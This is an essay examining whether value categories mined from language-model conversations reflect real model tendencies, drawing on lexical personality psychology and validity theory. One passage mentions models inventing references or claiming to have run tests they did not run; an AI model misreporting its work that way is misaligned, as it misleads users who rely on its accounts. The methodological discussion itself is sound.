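A trait is what someone is usually like, while a value is something they consider important. Psychologists have nevertheless extended the dictionary method from traits to values without much difficulty. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models*, summarise the usual steps. Researchers compile value words from dictionaries and thesauruses, remove synonyms and obscure terms, collect self-ratings or peer ratings, and look for factors in the ratings. Aavik and Allik (2002) did this for Estonian, and De Raad and colleagues (2016) compared value taxonomies from the Netherlands, Austria and Spain.

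In those studies, people rate words that someone else has chosen. *Values in Words* (Boyd et al., 2015) came closer to what a labeller does with conversations. Participants wrote freely about their values and about what they had been doing lately, and filled in a standard values questionnaire. Themes in the writing about values predicted everyday behaviour better than the questionnaire scores did. This is encouraging for finding values in text, because it suggests that people reveal things in their own words that a fixed list of questions misses. But the behaviours also came from free writing, so on Campbell and Fiske's reasoning the two pieces of writing share a method, which gives the themes an advantage over the questionnaire. Someone who writes a lot about church in one piece may do so in the other partly out of habit.

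### Value systems built for language models

If the method works on people's values, researchers could try it on the output of many language models instead of one company's logs. In an early attempt called ValueLex, Biedma and colleagues (2024) prompted more than 30 language models to produce value words, then used factor analysis and clustering by meaning to reduce these to three dimensions, which they called competence, character and integrity. Ye and colleagues argued that this way of collecting words was prone to response bias, and noted that Biedma and colleagues had not tested the resulting system for reliability or validity.

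Ye and colleagues' own method has five steps. First, a language model reads a large body of text written by other models and extracts "perceptions", short statements that express a value, such as a claim that everyone deserves equal opportunities. A second model names the value behind each perception. Software then removes near-duplicate names, keeping the more frequent one on the theory that frequency reflects importance. Next, a set of test subjects is scored on each remaining value by whether the perceptions in their answers support or oppose it. Finally, principal component analysis reduces the scores to a few factors.

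The test subjects were 33 models, each steered towards particular values by 21 different prompts, for a total of 693 subjects. The analysis produced five factors: social responsibility, risk-taking, rule-following, self-competence and rationality. Social responsibility, for example, is made up mainly of equity, empathy and teamwork. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently the values within a factor rise and fall together, ranged from .72 to .96. Psychologists usually want at least .70. But Ye and colleagues had already removed some values to get clear factors with good reliability, so the figures partly reflect that selection.

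They also compared their system with Schwartz's list of human values, in both its four-value and ten-value forms.

| Value system | CFI (1 is a perfect fit) | RMSEA (0 is a perfect fit) | Accuracy in predicting the safer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schwartz, four broad values | .56 | .10 | 81% ± 15 |
| Schwartz, ten values | .23 | .11 | 74% ± 16 |
| Ye and colleagues, five factors | .68 | .12 | 87% ± 9 |

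CFI and RMSEA are two standard measures of how well a proposed set of factors reproduces the correlations in the data. The new system has the best CFI, but its score of .68 is far below the .90 or more that psychologists usually look for. Its RMSEA is slightly worse than that of either version of Schwartz's system, and all three are above .08, which researchers often treat as the limit of acceptable fit. So the five factors may well describe language models better than Schwartz's categories do, but still describe them poorly.

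The safety result looks stronger, but it is only partial evidence of criterion validity, which means success at predicting an independently measured outcome. A simple classifier using only value scores identified the safer of two models 87 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Ye and colleagues took those value scores from the models' responses to prompts from a safety benchmark, then used them to predict the models' safety scores on the same benchmark. One grader will call a model socially responsible for refusing to explain how to make a bomb, and another will call it safe for the same refusal. A full test would need value scores from unrelated conversations.

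Ye and colleagues measured each model's values with two different sets of prompts, one based on psychological questionnaires and the other designed to provoke harmful answers. The two profiles correlated at .87 on average, which is the kind of consistency a disposition should produce. I'd want to compare that figure with the correlation between different models' profiles, though. If nearly every model scores high on social responsibility and low on risk-taking, any two profiles will match well, whether or not they belong to the same model.

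My main doubt concerns the 693 subjects. Thirty-three models are too few for a factor analysis of this many values. Steering each model 21 ways provides enough subjects, but much of the variation then comes from the prompts. When a model steered towards adventure also endorses boldness and change, this may show only that it can portray an adventurous person. The factors could accurately describe how language models portray people with various values without establishing how the models differ when nobody steers them.

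The measuring tool itself also warrants caution. *Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics* (Ye, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 791 human-written blogs. The language model that does the scoring agreed with reference answers about 90 per cent of the time on whether a statement was relevant to a value, and slightly more often on whether it supported or opposed the value. But when the researchers compared the tool's scores for whole blogs with scores from an established dictionary of value words, the two measures of each broad value correlated at only .04, .07, .04 and .09. With 791 blogs, a correlation below about .07 is hard to distinguish from zero. The researchers call the correlations "not strong" but take their direction as support. The dictionary may be at fault, since it only counts words and misses context. Still, accuracy on single statements does not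 guarantee that the tool will agree with another measure about the person who wrote them.

### The argument for mined values

Nobody seems to have made the full case that categories mined from real conversations track tendencies of the model, but its parts are easy to find in this literature. It goes roughly like this.

1. Communities coin and keep words for differences in conduct that matter to them, and words for values belong to that stock.
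2. A language model that has learned from human writing can apply those words to a reply about as well as a competent reader can.
3. Some value words keep occurring together across many replies, even after researchers account for the task, the topic and the user's own values. The most likely explanation is that the model's ways of replying really do vary along those lines.
4. Different models have different average positions on the resulting axes, and people who use the models notice the same differences.
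5. So the axes describe real tendencies of the models.

This is an inference to the best explanation, so the conclusion could be false even if every premise is true. The second premise has some early support, since human reviewers accepted nearly all the labels in the small sample that Huang and colleagues checked. The third is easier to challenge, because near-synonyms in the labeller's vocabulary could produce the same pattern.

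A sceptic might also say that the tendencies are too small to matter. On Warmth vs. Rigor, the two models furthest apart, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, differ by 0.27 standard deviations. If each model's conversations follow a bell curve of about the usual width, a randomly chosen Sonnet conversation will be warmer than a randomly chosen Opus one about 58 per cent of the time, which is not much better than chance.

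Defenders have a good answer, also used by personality psychologists, which is that a tendency that barely shows in one act can show clearly in the average of many. If the same person compares fifty independent conversations with each model, Sonnet's average will be warmer about 91 per cent of the time. Anthropic averaged over roughly 100,000 conversations per model, so chance is very unlikely to explain a gap of this size. A disposition only has to be a tendency, so a talkative person can still be quiet on some occasions.

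Differences between the models' users could also explain the result. Anthropic made Sonnet 4.6 the default model for free and Pro users at launch (Anthropic, *Claude Sonnet 4.6*), so people who talk to an Opus model are more likely to have chosen it deliberately. They may write differently, ask for different things or tolerate less cheerfulness. The controls for task, topic and user values should remove some of this difference, but probably not all of it.

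### Do people see the same differences?

Much of the evidence for the fourth premise comes from Anthropic's own comparison of the axes with people's impressions. In their 2026 study, Kearney and colleagues at Anthropic report that Claude.ai users say Opus 4.7 hedges more than other models. Staff described Opus 4.7 as relatively transparent, honest and humble, and Opus 4.6 as brief. Anthropic had called Sonnet 4.6 warm in its launch announcement. These impressions fit the measured profiles, and Anthropic concludes that the method is probably "tracking something real about how the models actually behave".

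The profiles are consistent with people's experience of the models, which gives the method some support, since a contradiction would have cast serious doubt on it. How much support depends on where people's impressions came from. The Decoder objects that the profiles largely agree with descriptions Anthropic had already published, so the agreement is not an independent check. Staff may know what character the company was trying to give each model, and users may have read the announcements. The objection is weaker for the comments about hedging, since a company has little reason to advertise that its new model hedges.

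The comparison was also loose. According to the announcement, Anthropic's safety researchers found Sonnet 4.6 to have a "broadly warm, honest, prosocial, and at times funny character". Warmth and humour appear in Sonnet's profile. But honesty is one of the strongest contributors to the Candor end of the fourth axis, which Anthropic associates with Opus 4.7, and its summary of Sonnet's profile mentions only deference, warmth and brevity. The axes also show only relative positions, so describing Sonnet as warm does not confirm that it is warmer than Opus. With several adjectives for each model and eight ends of axes to match them to, some agreement was likely.

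Researchers could run a better test without much difficulty. They would write down what the axes predict, then show people pairs of replies from the three models, with the names removed, and ask which model in each pair is warmer or more cautious. The raters should include people who have never used Claude. If their answers matched the predictions, that would be respectable evidence of convergent validity, because human readers and a labelling model are at least somewhat different methods. But both would be judging the same text, so the test would not show whether a model that writes cautiously also acts cautiously when carrying out a task.

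### Where the analogy weakens

The lexical hypothesis gives a reason to trust everyday words for personality. As Johnson describes it, the hypothesis assumes that people noticed important differences in one another over millennia and coined words for them. Many speakers used those words to describe people they had to live with, and the useless ones presumably dropped out. The 3,307 labels haven't been through this process. One language model produced them while reading a single week of conversations, and no community has had the chance to find out which ones are worth keeping.

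The labeller's words come from human languages, so the labels reflect some of that long process of selection. But that process produced distinctions for telling people apart, and the important differences between language models may lie elsewhere. Saucier and Srivastava suggest asking of any set of traits, "Important to whom and for what purpose?" People who use language models want to know, among other things, whether a model invents references or reports that it has run a test when it hasn't. A labeller that sees only the conversation will often miss this, and may well tag an invented reference as "thoroughness". A remedy in keeping with the lexical hypothesis is to collect the words that users have started to apply to models, which would surely include "hedging", and see what factors they produce.

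Gaps in a word list can also distort the factors that remain. Cattell left out most of the words for intellect because he was using an intelligence test instead, so later researchers interpreted the fifth factor as "culture". "Intellect" looked like the better name only after Goldberg and others put the missing words back. A similar accident could easily have happened with Anthropic's fixed list, and nobody could tell from the axes alone.

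The raters also differ. An acquaintance has seen someone in many situations, including some where being kind or honest meant giving something up. The labeller reads each conversation separately, so it has less evidence, but it also can't build up a general liking for someone and let that raise all their scores.

The small number of models is a more serious problem. Lexical studies compare hundreds of people, so researchers can see which traits go together, but Anthropic compared only three models. Three points lie on a plane, so three models can differ in at most two independent ways, however many axes researchers use to describe them. In the published figures, each model's Deference score is within 0.01 standard deviations of its Brevity score. The two axes are separate across conversations, but they distinguish the three models in practically the same way. Perhaps Opus 4.7 is both more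 cautious and more thorough than the other two, or perhaps it has one tendency, such as adding things the user didn't ask for, that moves both scores. Researchers would need more models to tell, including some that are cautious but brief.

Cattell's methods were worse than anything Anthropic did, yet the five factors held up because other researchers kept starting again with new word lists and new raters. In English at least, they kept finding much the same factors, though some strongly wanted to find something else. No one has yet tested the mined categories as Norman tested the five factors, by discarding the original list, collecting a new one and trying to show that the axes were an artifact of the first.

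## The case that the categories track the meanings of words

Norman failed to show that the five factors came from Cattell's word list, but one of his later experiments raised a more serious doubt about them. In *A Universal Conception of Personality Structure?* (1966), Passini and Norman had students rate one another after less than fifteen minutes in the same room, with no chance to talk. The students had seen little more than each other's clothes, faces and posture, yet their ratings produced nearly the same five factors as ratings by people who had known each other for years.

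The students did share a language, English. Someone who guesses from a tidy jacket that a stranger is responsible will probably also rate him as persevering, because the two words are close in meaning. If enough raters do this, ratings of "responsible" and "persevering" will correlate and a factor will appear, whether or not responsible people tend to persevere.

A sceptic about mined values thinks that a labelling model does the same. It reads one conversation at a time, which is about as much acquaintance as the students had. Anthropic explains its axes by noting that replies characterised as warm are often also characterised as encouraging and positive. The sceptic answers that this is a fact about the characterisations, and would hold for almost any texts if the labeller treats the three words as near-synonyms.

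McCrae and Costa, who did much to establish the five factors, say one of the strongest arguments for them is that they appear in both self-reports and ratings by others. That argument is weaker given that the factors also appear in ratings of strangers, since raters who share a language should produce the same factors whomever they rate. But shared word meanings can't explain why raters agree about particular people. Norman and Goldberg reported in 1966 that this agreement grew the better raters knew the people they rated, while the factors stayed much the same. So the sceptic's case is mainly about which labels go together, and much less about whether one person or model differs from another.

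### Ratings against counted acts

In the 1970s the anthropologists Richard Shweder and Roy D'Andrade developed the doubt into a theory that people who rate others from memory can't recall which acts went together, so they fill the gaps using similarity of meaning. Their evidence came from seven studies, each with three tables of correlations, based on counts that observers made while watching, later ratings, and judgements of how similar the category words were. Romer and Revelle (1984), in *Personality Traits*, report that on average the ratings matched the similarity judgements well (.75), but the counts matched only weakly with the similarity judgements (.26) and the ratings (.25).

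Theodore Newcomb's 1931 observations of 30 boys at a summer camp show how much ratings can differ from counts of behavior. The correlation between loudly expressing delight or disapproval and talking a lot at the table was .08 in the counts but .92 in the ratings.

Block, Weiss and Thorne objected in 1979 that counting acts is a poor way to measure a complex psychological concept. Shweder and D'Andrade agreed but considered the objection irrelevant, because they were testing memory and needed something simple to check it against. Romer and Revelle found a more specific fault, which is that observers usually record each act under only the category that fits best. "You could try the library" is both advice and a suggestion, but the observer records only one of them, so the counts for advising and suggesting look unrelated even if the same people do both.

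To show the effect, Romer and Revelle gave eight graduate students 32 sentences about eight fictional men, such as "Rick was self-confident at the meeting". Four students chose the best of eight trait words for each sentence, and the other four rated each sentence on all eight words. All eight students then rated the men from memory. The figures are average correlations between the resulting tables.

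| Tables compared | One word per sentence | All eight words rated |
|---|---|---|
| Word meanings and immediate records | .40 | .71 |
| Word meanings and ratings from memory | .67 | .63 |
| Immediate records and ratings from memory | .45 | .91 |

When the immediate records used one word per sentence, Shweder and D'Andrade's pattern reappeared. When they used all eight words, the records already followed the words' meanings, so memory added no distortion.

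The experiment was tiny, its "acts" were sentences built from trait words, and each man did only one kind of thing. Any correlation between dominance and extraversion across the eight men therefore arose because readers take a dominant act to be somewhat extraverted. Romer and Revelle regard this as competent use of language, which seems right to me, but it supports much of the sceptic's case. Berman and Kenny (1976), in *Correlational bias in observer ratings*, likewise found that raters' assumptions about which traits go together affected both immediate and delayed ratings. The bias was about the same size whatever the actual correlation was.

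The claim that correlations between trait words partly restate the words' meanings has survived, although the claim that memory invents the structure of personality has fared badly. Only the surviving claim matters for AI values, because Anthropic's labeller works from the text of the conversation rather than from memory. It marks all 339 values as present or absent, like the students who rated every sentence on all eight words, and those students' immediate records followed word meanings most closely.

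One remedy is to record acts before values. Semin and Greenslade argue in *Differential Contributions of Linguistic Factors to Memory-Based Ratings* that similarity of meaning affects ratings that use trait adjectives but not ratings that use verbs describing behaviour. A labeller could first write "corrected the date" or "declined to choose", and researchers could see which acts occur together before anyone labels them rigour or respect for autonomy.

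### Five reasons for one correlation

*Why Do Judgments on Different Person-Descriptive Attributes Correlate With One Another?* (Leising, Borgstede and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes five reasons why two ratings might correlate. The examples for people come from the paper, and the last column extends each reason to value labels.

| Reason | In ratings of people | In labels on replies |
|---|---|---|
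| A common cause | A brain injury causes both headache and dizziness | Training makes a model both greet users kindly and praise their work |
| One characteristic affects the other | Getting into fights costs someone jobs | Finding an error leads the model to explain the correction |
| Shared meaning | "Punctual" and "reliable" both reflect how late someone arrives | "Warmth" and "encouragement" both reflect the phrase "great start" |
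| The rater's attitude | People call their friends joyful and not jealous | A labeller that approves of a reply adds every admiring label |
| Response style | Some raters agree with any statement | A labeller marks more values as present in some replies, whatever their content |

Only the first two reasons would show how a model's ways of replying are connected. With a single labeller, a fixed response style can't produce correlations, because it affects every reply equally. Correlations can arise if the labeller's threshold shifts, for instance if it applies labels more readily to longer replies.

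### Structure with nobody to rate

If word meanings produce the correlations, we should be able to predict them without collecting any ratings. *Predicting Survey Responses* (Arnulf, Larsen and colleagues, 2014) tested this with workplace questionnaires on leadership, motivation and similar subjects. Software estimated how similar the items were in meaning, and these estimates explained 60 to 86 per cent of the variation in employees' response patterns. The method did much worse on a personality test, which weakens the case for reducing the five factors to semantics.

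Cutler and Condon (2022), in *Deep Lexical Hypothesis*, looked for the structure of personality inside a language model. They gave Microsoft's DeBERTa a sentence in which friends describe a person with two words, a given adjective and a blank. The model represents its predictions for the blank as a list of 1,024 numbers. Cutler and Condon collected these lists for 435 adjectives, correlated them, and ran the same analysis that researchers run on people's ratings. Adjectives end up close together when the model predicts similar words alongside them.

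The three largest components resembled agreeableness, extraversion and conscientiousness. Their similarity to the components from 899 human ratings was .89, .79 and .79, where 1 means identical. By the usual convention, which Cutler and Condon cite, only the first counts as even fairly similar. Neuroticism and intellect did not appear as distinct components in any of the 18 models Cutler and Condon tried. Those models are small and old by current standards, and the larger and newer ones generally did better, so the absence of these two factors may reflect the models' limits more than the structure of personality.

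The lexical hypothesis predicts that the same structure will appear in language, so Cutler and Condon don't think they have debunked anything by finding it there. They explicitly separate their result from Shweder and D'Andrade's claim. They think "kind" and "generous" may appear together in text because kind people often are generous, and a rater who relies on that association is drawing on the experience of millions of speakers.

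This defence doesn't transfer well to AI. A labeller learns its associations mainly from writing about humans. If that writing seldom describes the same person as both "rigorous" and "warm", the labeller may be less likely to apply both words to one reply, even if the model that wrote the reply combines the two traits easily.

There is also good evidence that ratings of real people reflect more than word meanings. Peabody and Goldberg (1989), in *Some Determinants of Factor Structures From Personality-Trait Descriptors*, used 57 pairs of opposite adjectives in two ways. Some judges rated how similar the words were in meaning, and other people used the pairs as scales to describe themselves or acquaintances. The resulting factors were broadly alike but differed in some details. In the judgments of meaning, "sociable" correlated .84 with "warm". In the descriptions of people, it correlated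 .31 with "warm" and .46 with "talkative", apparently because the raters had noticed that talkative people can be cold.

Another difference is directly relevant to lists of values. The judgements of meaning produced a small factor of honest, moral and fair. In descriptions of actual people, that factor disappeared and its three scales joined agreeableness and conscientiousness. English speakers evidently have a category for moral words, but in these data it didn't correspond to a separate way in which people differed.

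### Good words and bad words

Most words that describe people also praise or blame them. Peabody and Goldberg could rearrange their three largest factors into one dimension of general approval and two descriptive dimensions, which they called tight versus loose and assertive versus unassertive. Much of what looks like personality structure is therefore how much raters like or dislike the people they rate.

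Leising and colleagues collect evidence that personality ratings partly reflect how flattering the words are. Pettersson and colleagues had people describe themselves with sets of four words such as "assertive", "overbearing", "modest" and "submissive". The first two describe similar conduct, as do the last two, but "assertive" and "modest" are compliments. The compliments grouped together on the largest factor despite their opposite meanings. When Bäckström and Björklund reworded questionnaire items to make them less flattering or damning, the strength of the general factor fell from .53 to .27. Related studies found that neutral items predicted outcomes about as well as the originals, which suggests that the evaluative wording had added little information.

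Raters may also have good reasons for approving of someone. Leising and colleagues note that when researchers statistically removed people's tendency to give flattering answers, agreement between raters sometimes fell. McCrae and Costa argued that some people do make a better impression than others, so the correction removed real differences along with the bias.

Nearly all value labels are favourable. Even opposite ends of Anthropic's axes are desirable, since people like both depth and brevity. A labeller that approved of some replies more than others would produce one large axis, from replies with many admiring labels to replies with few. None of the four published axes looks like that. Either general approval had little effect or some step in the analysis removed it.

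But there is more than one kind of approval. *Inferential Costs of Trait Centrality in Impression Formation* describes earlier work by Rosenberg and colleagues, who found that people's assumptions about which traits go together follow two evaluative dimensions, one intellectual and one social. Warmth vs. Rigor looks much like a choice between social and intellectual praise. A labeller that tends to give each reply only one kind of praise could produce this axis even from replies that are both friendly and exact.

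Researchers could check whether the labeller tracks the meanings of words by adding an unflattering counterpart for each label, such as "flattery" for "warmth", "timidity" for "caution" and "curtness" for "brevity". If replies labelled "caution" also tend to get "timidity", the labeller is responding to conduct that both words describe. If those replies tend to get "warmth" and "brevity" instead, the labeller is probably applying labels because they are favourable.

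### Block's objections

Jack Block, one of the critics of Shweder and D'Andrade, also wrote the best-known attack on the five factors, *A Contrarian View of the Five-Factor Approach to Personality Description* (1995). He argued that researchers had largely settled the result when they chose the variables, that factor analysis cannot determine how many factors there are, and that the names of the factors were vague and kept changing.

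Peabody and Goldberg agree that the choice of variables is by far the most important influence on any factor structure. Norman's widely used set of twenty scales, for example, contains the four purest markers of each factor and no scales that fall between factors, so later analyses of those scales were almost certain to find the same five factors. Goldberg and Saucier replied to Block in a paper titled *So What Do You Propose We Use Instead?*, but their 1996 study is a more substantial answer. Partly because of worries about how earlier researchers had selected words, they chose its 435 adjectives by how familiar people found them, and they still found the five factors.

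The number of factors is harder to defend. Analysts often plot the sizes of the successive factors and stop where the curve flattens. *Intimations of a New Paradigm for Lexical Studies in Psychology* (Saucier, 2022) calls this method partly subjective. Saucier and a colleague found that structures with 30 or more narrow factors can hold up across different methods, and that longer word lists support more factors. He would still keep the small models, because they are simpler and perhaps slightly easier to replicate. On this view, five is a convenient level of detail, and presumably four is too.

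Saucier describes the broad factors as collages whose contents vary somewhat between questionnaires and languages, so their names are imprecise. An imprecise name does little harm when everyone can look up the items, but it does more when readers see only "Caution" and decide for themselves what it covers. One reader will think of warnings about medicine and another of a model that refuses to help.

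### A labeller with one habit

A simple calculation shows how large an effect a verbal habit can have. Suppose that, among 1,000 replies, some open with a friendly remark and some urge the user to keep going. Replies that open with a friendly remark are no more likely than the others to urge the user to keep going.

The labeller correctly applies "warmth" to the 300 replies with a friendly opening. It adds "encouragement" to 80 per cent of the replies it has labelled warm and 10 per cent of the rest, regardless of what the replies encourage the user to do.

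| | "Encouragement" | No "encouragement" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Warmth" | 240 | 60 | 300 |
| No "warmth" | 70 | 630 | 700 |
| Total | 310 | 690 | 1,000 |

If the labels were independent, both would appear in .30 × .31 = 9.3 per cent of replies. They actually appear together in 24 per cent. The correlation is the difference between these proportions, divided by the two labels' standard deviations:

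r = (.24 − .093) / √(.30 × .70 × .31 × .69) ≈ .147 / .212 ≈ .69

The correlation of .69, which most psychologists would consider strong, comes entirely from the labeller. Principal component analysis would combine the two labels into one dimension that accounts for about 85 per cent of their variation.

Controlling for the task doesn't help, because the habit operates within each task. If half the replies about bereavement have friendly openings, the labels will correlate at about .70 among those replies. If only a tenth of the replies about tax have them, the correlation among the tax replies will still be about .56. A larger sample would make these estimates more precise but wouldn't remove the habit's effect.

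The habit can also distort comparisons between models. Suppose one model opens with a friendly remark in 35 per cent of replies and another in 25 per cent, and both urge users on equally often. The labeller will find "encouragement" in 34.5 per cent of the first model's replies and 27.5 per cent of the second's. The models do differ, so the sceptic can accept that Sonnet 4.6 writes differently from Opus 4.7. But the labeller has recorded a difference in friendly openings as a difference in encouragement, and a company that tried to correct the second model's lack of encouragement would be working on a fault the model doesn't have.

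Anthropic merged similar labels, which must have removed many such pairs, but positive framing, warmth, positivity and encouragement all remain separate labels at the Warmth end.

Researchers could test this by showing the labeller only the words, without any conversations. For each of the 57,291 possible pairs, they would ask how likely a reply that expresses one value is to express the other, then compare the answers with the correlations in the real logs. D'Andrade did something similar with personality words in 1965, and Leising and colleagues report that similarity ratings predicted the outcome of factor analyses almost perfectly. If the labeller's guesses predicted the correlations equally well, the conversations would have added almost nothing to the axes. The pairs to study would be those it guessed wrong, like "sociable" and "warm" in Peabody and Goldberg's data.

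### What 15 per cent means

Anthropic's four axes capture 15 per cent of the variation in the labels after the controls. If the 339 labels were uncorrelated and had equal variance, four axes would capture 4/339 of the variation, or about 1.2 per cent. The actual share is nearly thirteen times as large, so the labels are clearly correlated with one another.

Saucier says five factors account for about a quarter of the variation in lexical studies of people. When Cutler and Condon reanalysed ratings on 435 adjectives, five factors accounted for 22.4 per cent, against a baseline of 5/435, or about 1.1 per cent. On a quick reading, Anthropic's axes are weaker than the Big Five but roughly comparable.

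I wouldn't rely on that comparison, because the baseline of 1.2 per cent assumes that every label counts equally. If the analyst leaves the labels as ones and zeros, a label that appears in half of the replies has about 25 times the variance of one that appears in 1 per cent. With four labels of the common kind and 335 of the rare kind, four axes would capture 23 per cent of the variation just by matching the four common labels, even if all the labels were unrelated.

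Rare labels can also lower the figure. A label that appears in 1 per cent of replies cannot correlate above about .15 with one that appears in 30 per cent, even if the rarer label never appears without the more common one. This affects people's ratings on a seven-point scale much less. Those ratings also summarise a long acquaintance, whereas each row in Anthropic's data is a single conversation and includes whatever was peculiar to it. Anthropic had also already removed whatever it could attribute to task, topic and the user's values, and lexical studies have no equivalent step.

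A higher percentage would not make the axes more real either. Peabody and Goldberg's factors accounted for 40 to 58 per cent of the variation when people described themselves or others, but 75 to 83 per cent when judges only compared the meanings of words. The first five components in Cutler and Condon's language-model data accounted for about 52 per cent on average, more than twice the figure for human ratings of the same adjectives. If Anthropic had reported 60 per cent, a sceptic would have had more reason to suspect the labeller. The modest figure it did report slightly favours the other side, if anything.

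The remaining 85 per cent isn't necessarily error. Saucier argues that personality data "are not 75% noise", because narrower factors can be found in what the broad ones leave unexplained. The unexplained part of the value labels probably mixes labelling mistakes with narrow habits of the models, such as often ending on a question, that don't belong to any of the four axes.

### Rewriting the replies

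The most direct way to separate conduct from wording is to change one and keep the other, which is easy to do with text. Leising and colleagues point out that researchers have hardly ever tested which facts about a person lead to which ratings, largely because of the effort involved.

Suppose a user shares a short story with an obvious plot hole and asks whether it is ready to send to a magazine. The model replies, "To be honest, it isn't ready," and explains the problem. Researchers write three more versions of the reply, of about the same length, and have the labeller mark all four for honesty.

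| Version | Verdict on the story | Wording | If the label follows conduct | If the label follows wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Not ready, because of the hole | Frank | Present | Present |
| Softened | Not ready, because of the hole | Gentle | Present | Absent |
| Falsely frank | Ready, with no mention of the hole | Frank | Absent | Present |
| Flattering | Ready, with no mention of the hole | Gentle | Absent | Absent |

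The middle two versions separate the explanations. A labeller that labels "To be honest, this is ready" as honesty is responding to the phrase rather than the story. The label probably depends on both, and a few hundred such sets would show how much it depends on each. Someone other than the labelling model should write the versions, and human readers should confirm that the softened reply gives the same advice.

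In a variant that tests the axes themselves, researchers add a friendly opening to a reply, change nothing else, and see which labels become more common. In the invented example, "encouragement" would rise from 10 to 80 per cent of replies. If one greeting also raised "positivity" and "positive framing" in real replies, the Warmth end of the axis would partly reflect a single cue that the labeller had counted four times. If only "warmth" became more common, the sceptic would need another explanation for why the four labels occur together in the logs.

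The test works better for some values than for others. Honesty, rigour and caution depend on what a reply asserts or recommends, so an editor can change the tone without changing them. But speaking gently to someone is itself a way of treating them well, so a rewrite that removes the gentle words also removes some of the warm conduct. At the warm end of the axis, the sceptic and the defender may therefore be describing the same thing.

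## The case for claiming only what the model expressed

Suppose a model tells a bereaved user that it is sorry and that there is no right way to grieve. A defender of mined values credits the model with a warm tendency, and a sceptic suspects that the labeller has given one phrase four different labels. Both can agree that the user got a kind reply, and people who take the middle position claim only that much. They treat a taxonomy as a record of the values readers find in a set of replies, and they hold that this record can be accurate whether or not the model has any lasting trait.

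Officially, both Anthropic studies claim only what the model expressed. Huang and colleagues disclaim any view of the model's intrinsic properties and concede that it is "impossible to fully determine underlying values from conversational data alone". The Decoder reports that Anthropic explicitly said the 2026 study describes patterns in the responses and does not ascribe values to Claude as an agent.

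A taxonomy that claims only what the model expressed is still useful. Someone who wants to know what sort of advice people got last month about leaving their jobs doesn't need a theory of what goes on inside Claude. Even if a company's instructions made the model sound cautious, users read cautious advice, and a count of cautious replies is correct.

### Dispositions as counts

Psychologists have tried something similar with people. In *The Act Frequency Approach to Personality*, Buss and Craik (1983) argued that calling Mary arrogant means she performed more arrogant acts than is normal over some period. The description summarises her conduct but does not explain it.

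To measure dominance, Buss and Craik first asked people to describe dominant acts they had seen, such as giving the orders that got a group organised. Other people then rated how good an example of dominance each act was. Finally, participants reported which of the acts they had performed and how often. Buss and Craik called the total an act trend. They also called it a disposition, but in a weaker sense than usual, because it covers only what has already happened.

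Anthropic's profiles resemble act trends because they average over many replies and compare each model with a norm. But Buss and Craik described the acts before deciding what they exemplified, while Anthropic's labeller goes straight from a reply to a value. The labeller's notes contain the material needed to describe the acts first, and Anthropic groups these notes into behaviours such as correcting details or asking for evidence. Researchers could count those behaviours directly and have outsiders judge how well each exemplifies rigour.

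Jack Block complained in 1989 that researchers using the act frequency approach claimed to study acts but mostly studied people's memories of them. This criticism largely doesn't apply to conversation logs, because they contain every word of every reply.

The standard objection, that an act trend can't explain the acts it summarises, is harder to answer. Saying that a model warned a user about a loan "because it is cautious" explains nothing if "cautious" just means that the model often gives warnings.

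An act trend also predicts future conduct only if conditions stay similar. Suppose a model warns of risks in 60 per cent of conversations about health and 10 per cent of conversations about travel. If a fifth of its conversations are about health and the rest are about travel, it warns in 20 per cent overall. If a flu outbreak then raises the health share to half, the overall figure rises to 35 per cent, although the model would answer each question as before. Controlling for topic would account for this shift, but no control can show how often the model would warn in a kind of conversation that isn't in the logs.

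Test conditions can greatly affect how often a model shows a behaviour. Korpman (2026), in *Did Claude Lose Religion, or Did Anthropic's Tests Miss It?*, re-examined a test in which two copies of Claude talk to each other, which Anthropic has used since 2025 to study Claude's tendency to drift into spiritual language. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 5 per cent in the two-copy test but 98 per cent when a single copy produced a monologue. Either figure could accurately summarise its own setting, but someone who had only the first would have concluded that the tendency was nearly gone.

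Buss and Craik took their answer from the philosopher Stuart Hampshire. A glass can be brittle without ever breaking, because brittleness concerns what would happen if someone dropped it. Hampshire thought that words for character depend on actual conduct, so a person who has never done anything generous doesn't count as generous. He may be right about how people use the word "generous", but a company deciding whether to give a model access to its bank account needs to know what the model would do in a situation it has never been in, and an act trend doesn't show that.

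With a model, at least, researchers can create situations and test when a behaviour occurs without claiming to know what causes it. Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026), in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, placed five models from different companies in seven settings where they dealt with other AI models. They wanted to measure welfare regard, which they define as a disposition to consider how one's actions might benefit or harm others for those others' own sake. They claim to have measured only "apparent" welfare regard, because a model might protect another for a different reason. But because they varied the conditions, they learned more than an act trend would show. Claude Opus 4.8 showed more apparent regard when helping required less sacrifice, when the other model was larger and when the other model expressed more distress.

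### What each use has to show

If a taxonomy can be good enough for one purpose and not for another, asking simply whether it is valid isn't very useful. Michael Kane, a specialist in educational testing, based a method on this idea in *An Argument-Based Approach to Validity* (1992). Under his method, anyone proposing to use a score writes out each step from the raw performance to the final conclusion or decision, then looks for evidence on the most doubtful steps. Strong evidence for one step doesn't make up for a weak step elsewhere.

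Kane's example was an algebra test that a college uses to send students either to calculus or to a remedial course. To justify this policy, the college needs to show that weak students do better in calculus after taking the remedial course, even if the test measures algebra very accurately.

For value labels, the first step is to label each reply in a sample, and the second is to generalise from that sample to all the replies of some period. A user may then want to extend the findings to other models, later versions or new situations. The table lists four uses, from least to most demanding.

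| Use | Example of a claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Describing last month's replies | Claude urged caution in 12 per cent of them | A sample that matches real traffic; readers who agree with the labels; an estimate of how often the labeller misses a value or adds one |
| Comparing models | Opus 4.7 urges caution more often than Sonnet 4.6 | Similar requests to both models, ideally identical ones; a labeller equally accurate for both |
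| Flagging change after an update | The update made Claude less cautious | The same labeller, value list and reference point before and after; the size of normal fluctuations; more than one setting |
| Forecasting conduct in new conditions | Claude will check with the user before it moves money | Predictions written down in advance; tests in those conditions that record actions as well as words |

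Even the first use can produce many false labels. Suppose 100 replies in 10,000 express a certain value. The labeller finds all of them but also wrongly marks 1 per cent of the other 9,900, which adds 99 false labels. It is right about 99 per cent of the replies, but about half of its labels for that value are wrong. With a fixed list of 339 values, the same error rate would add about three false labels per conversation, on average.

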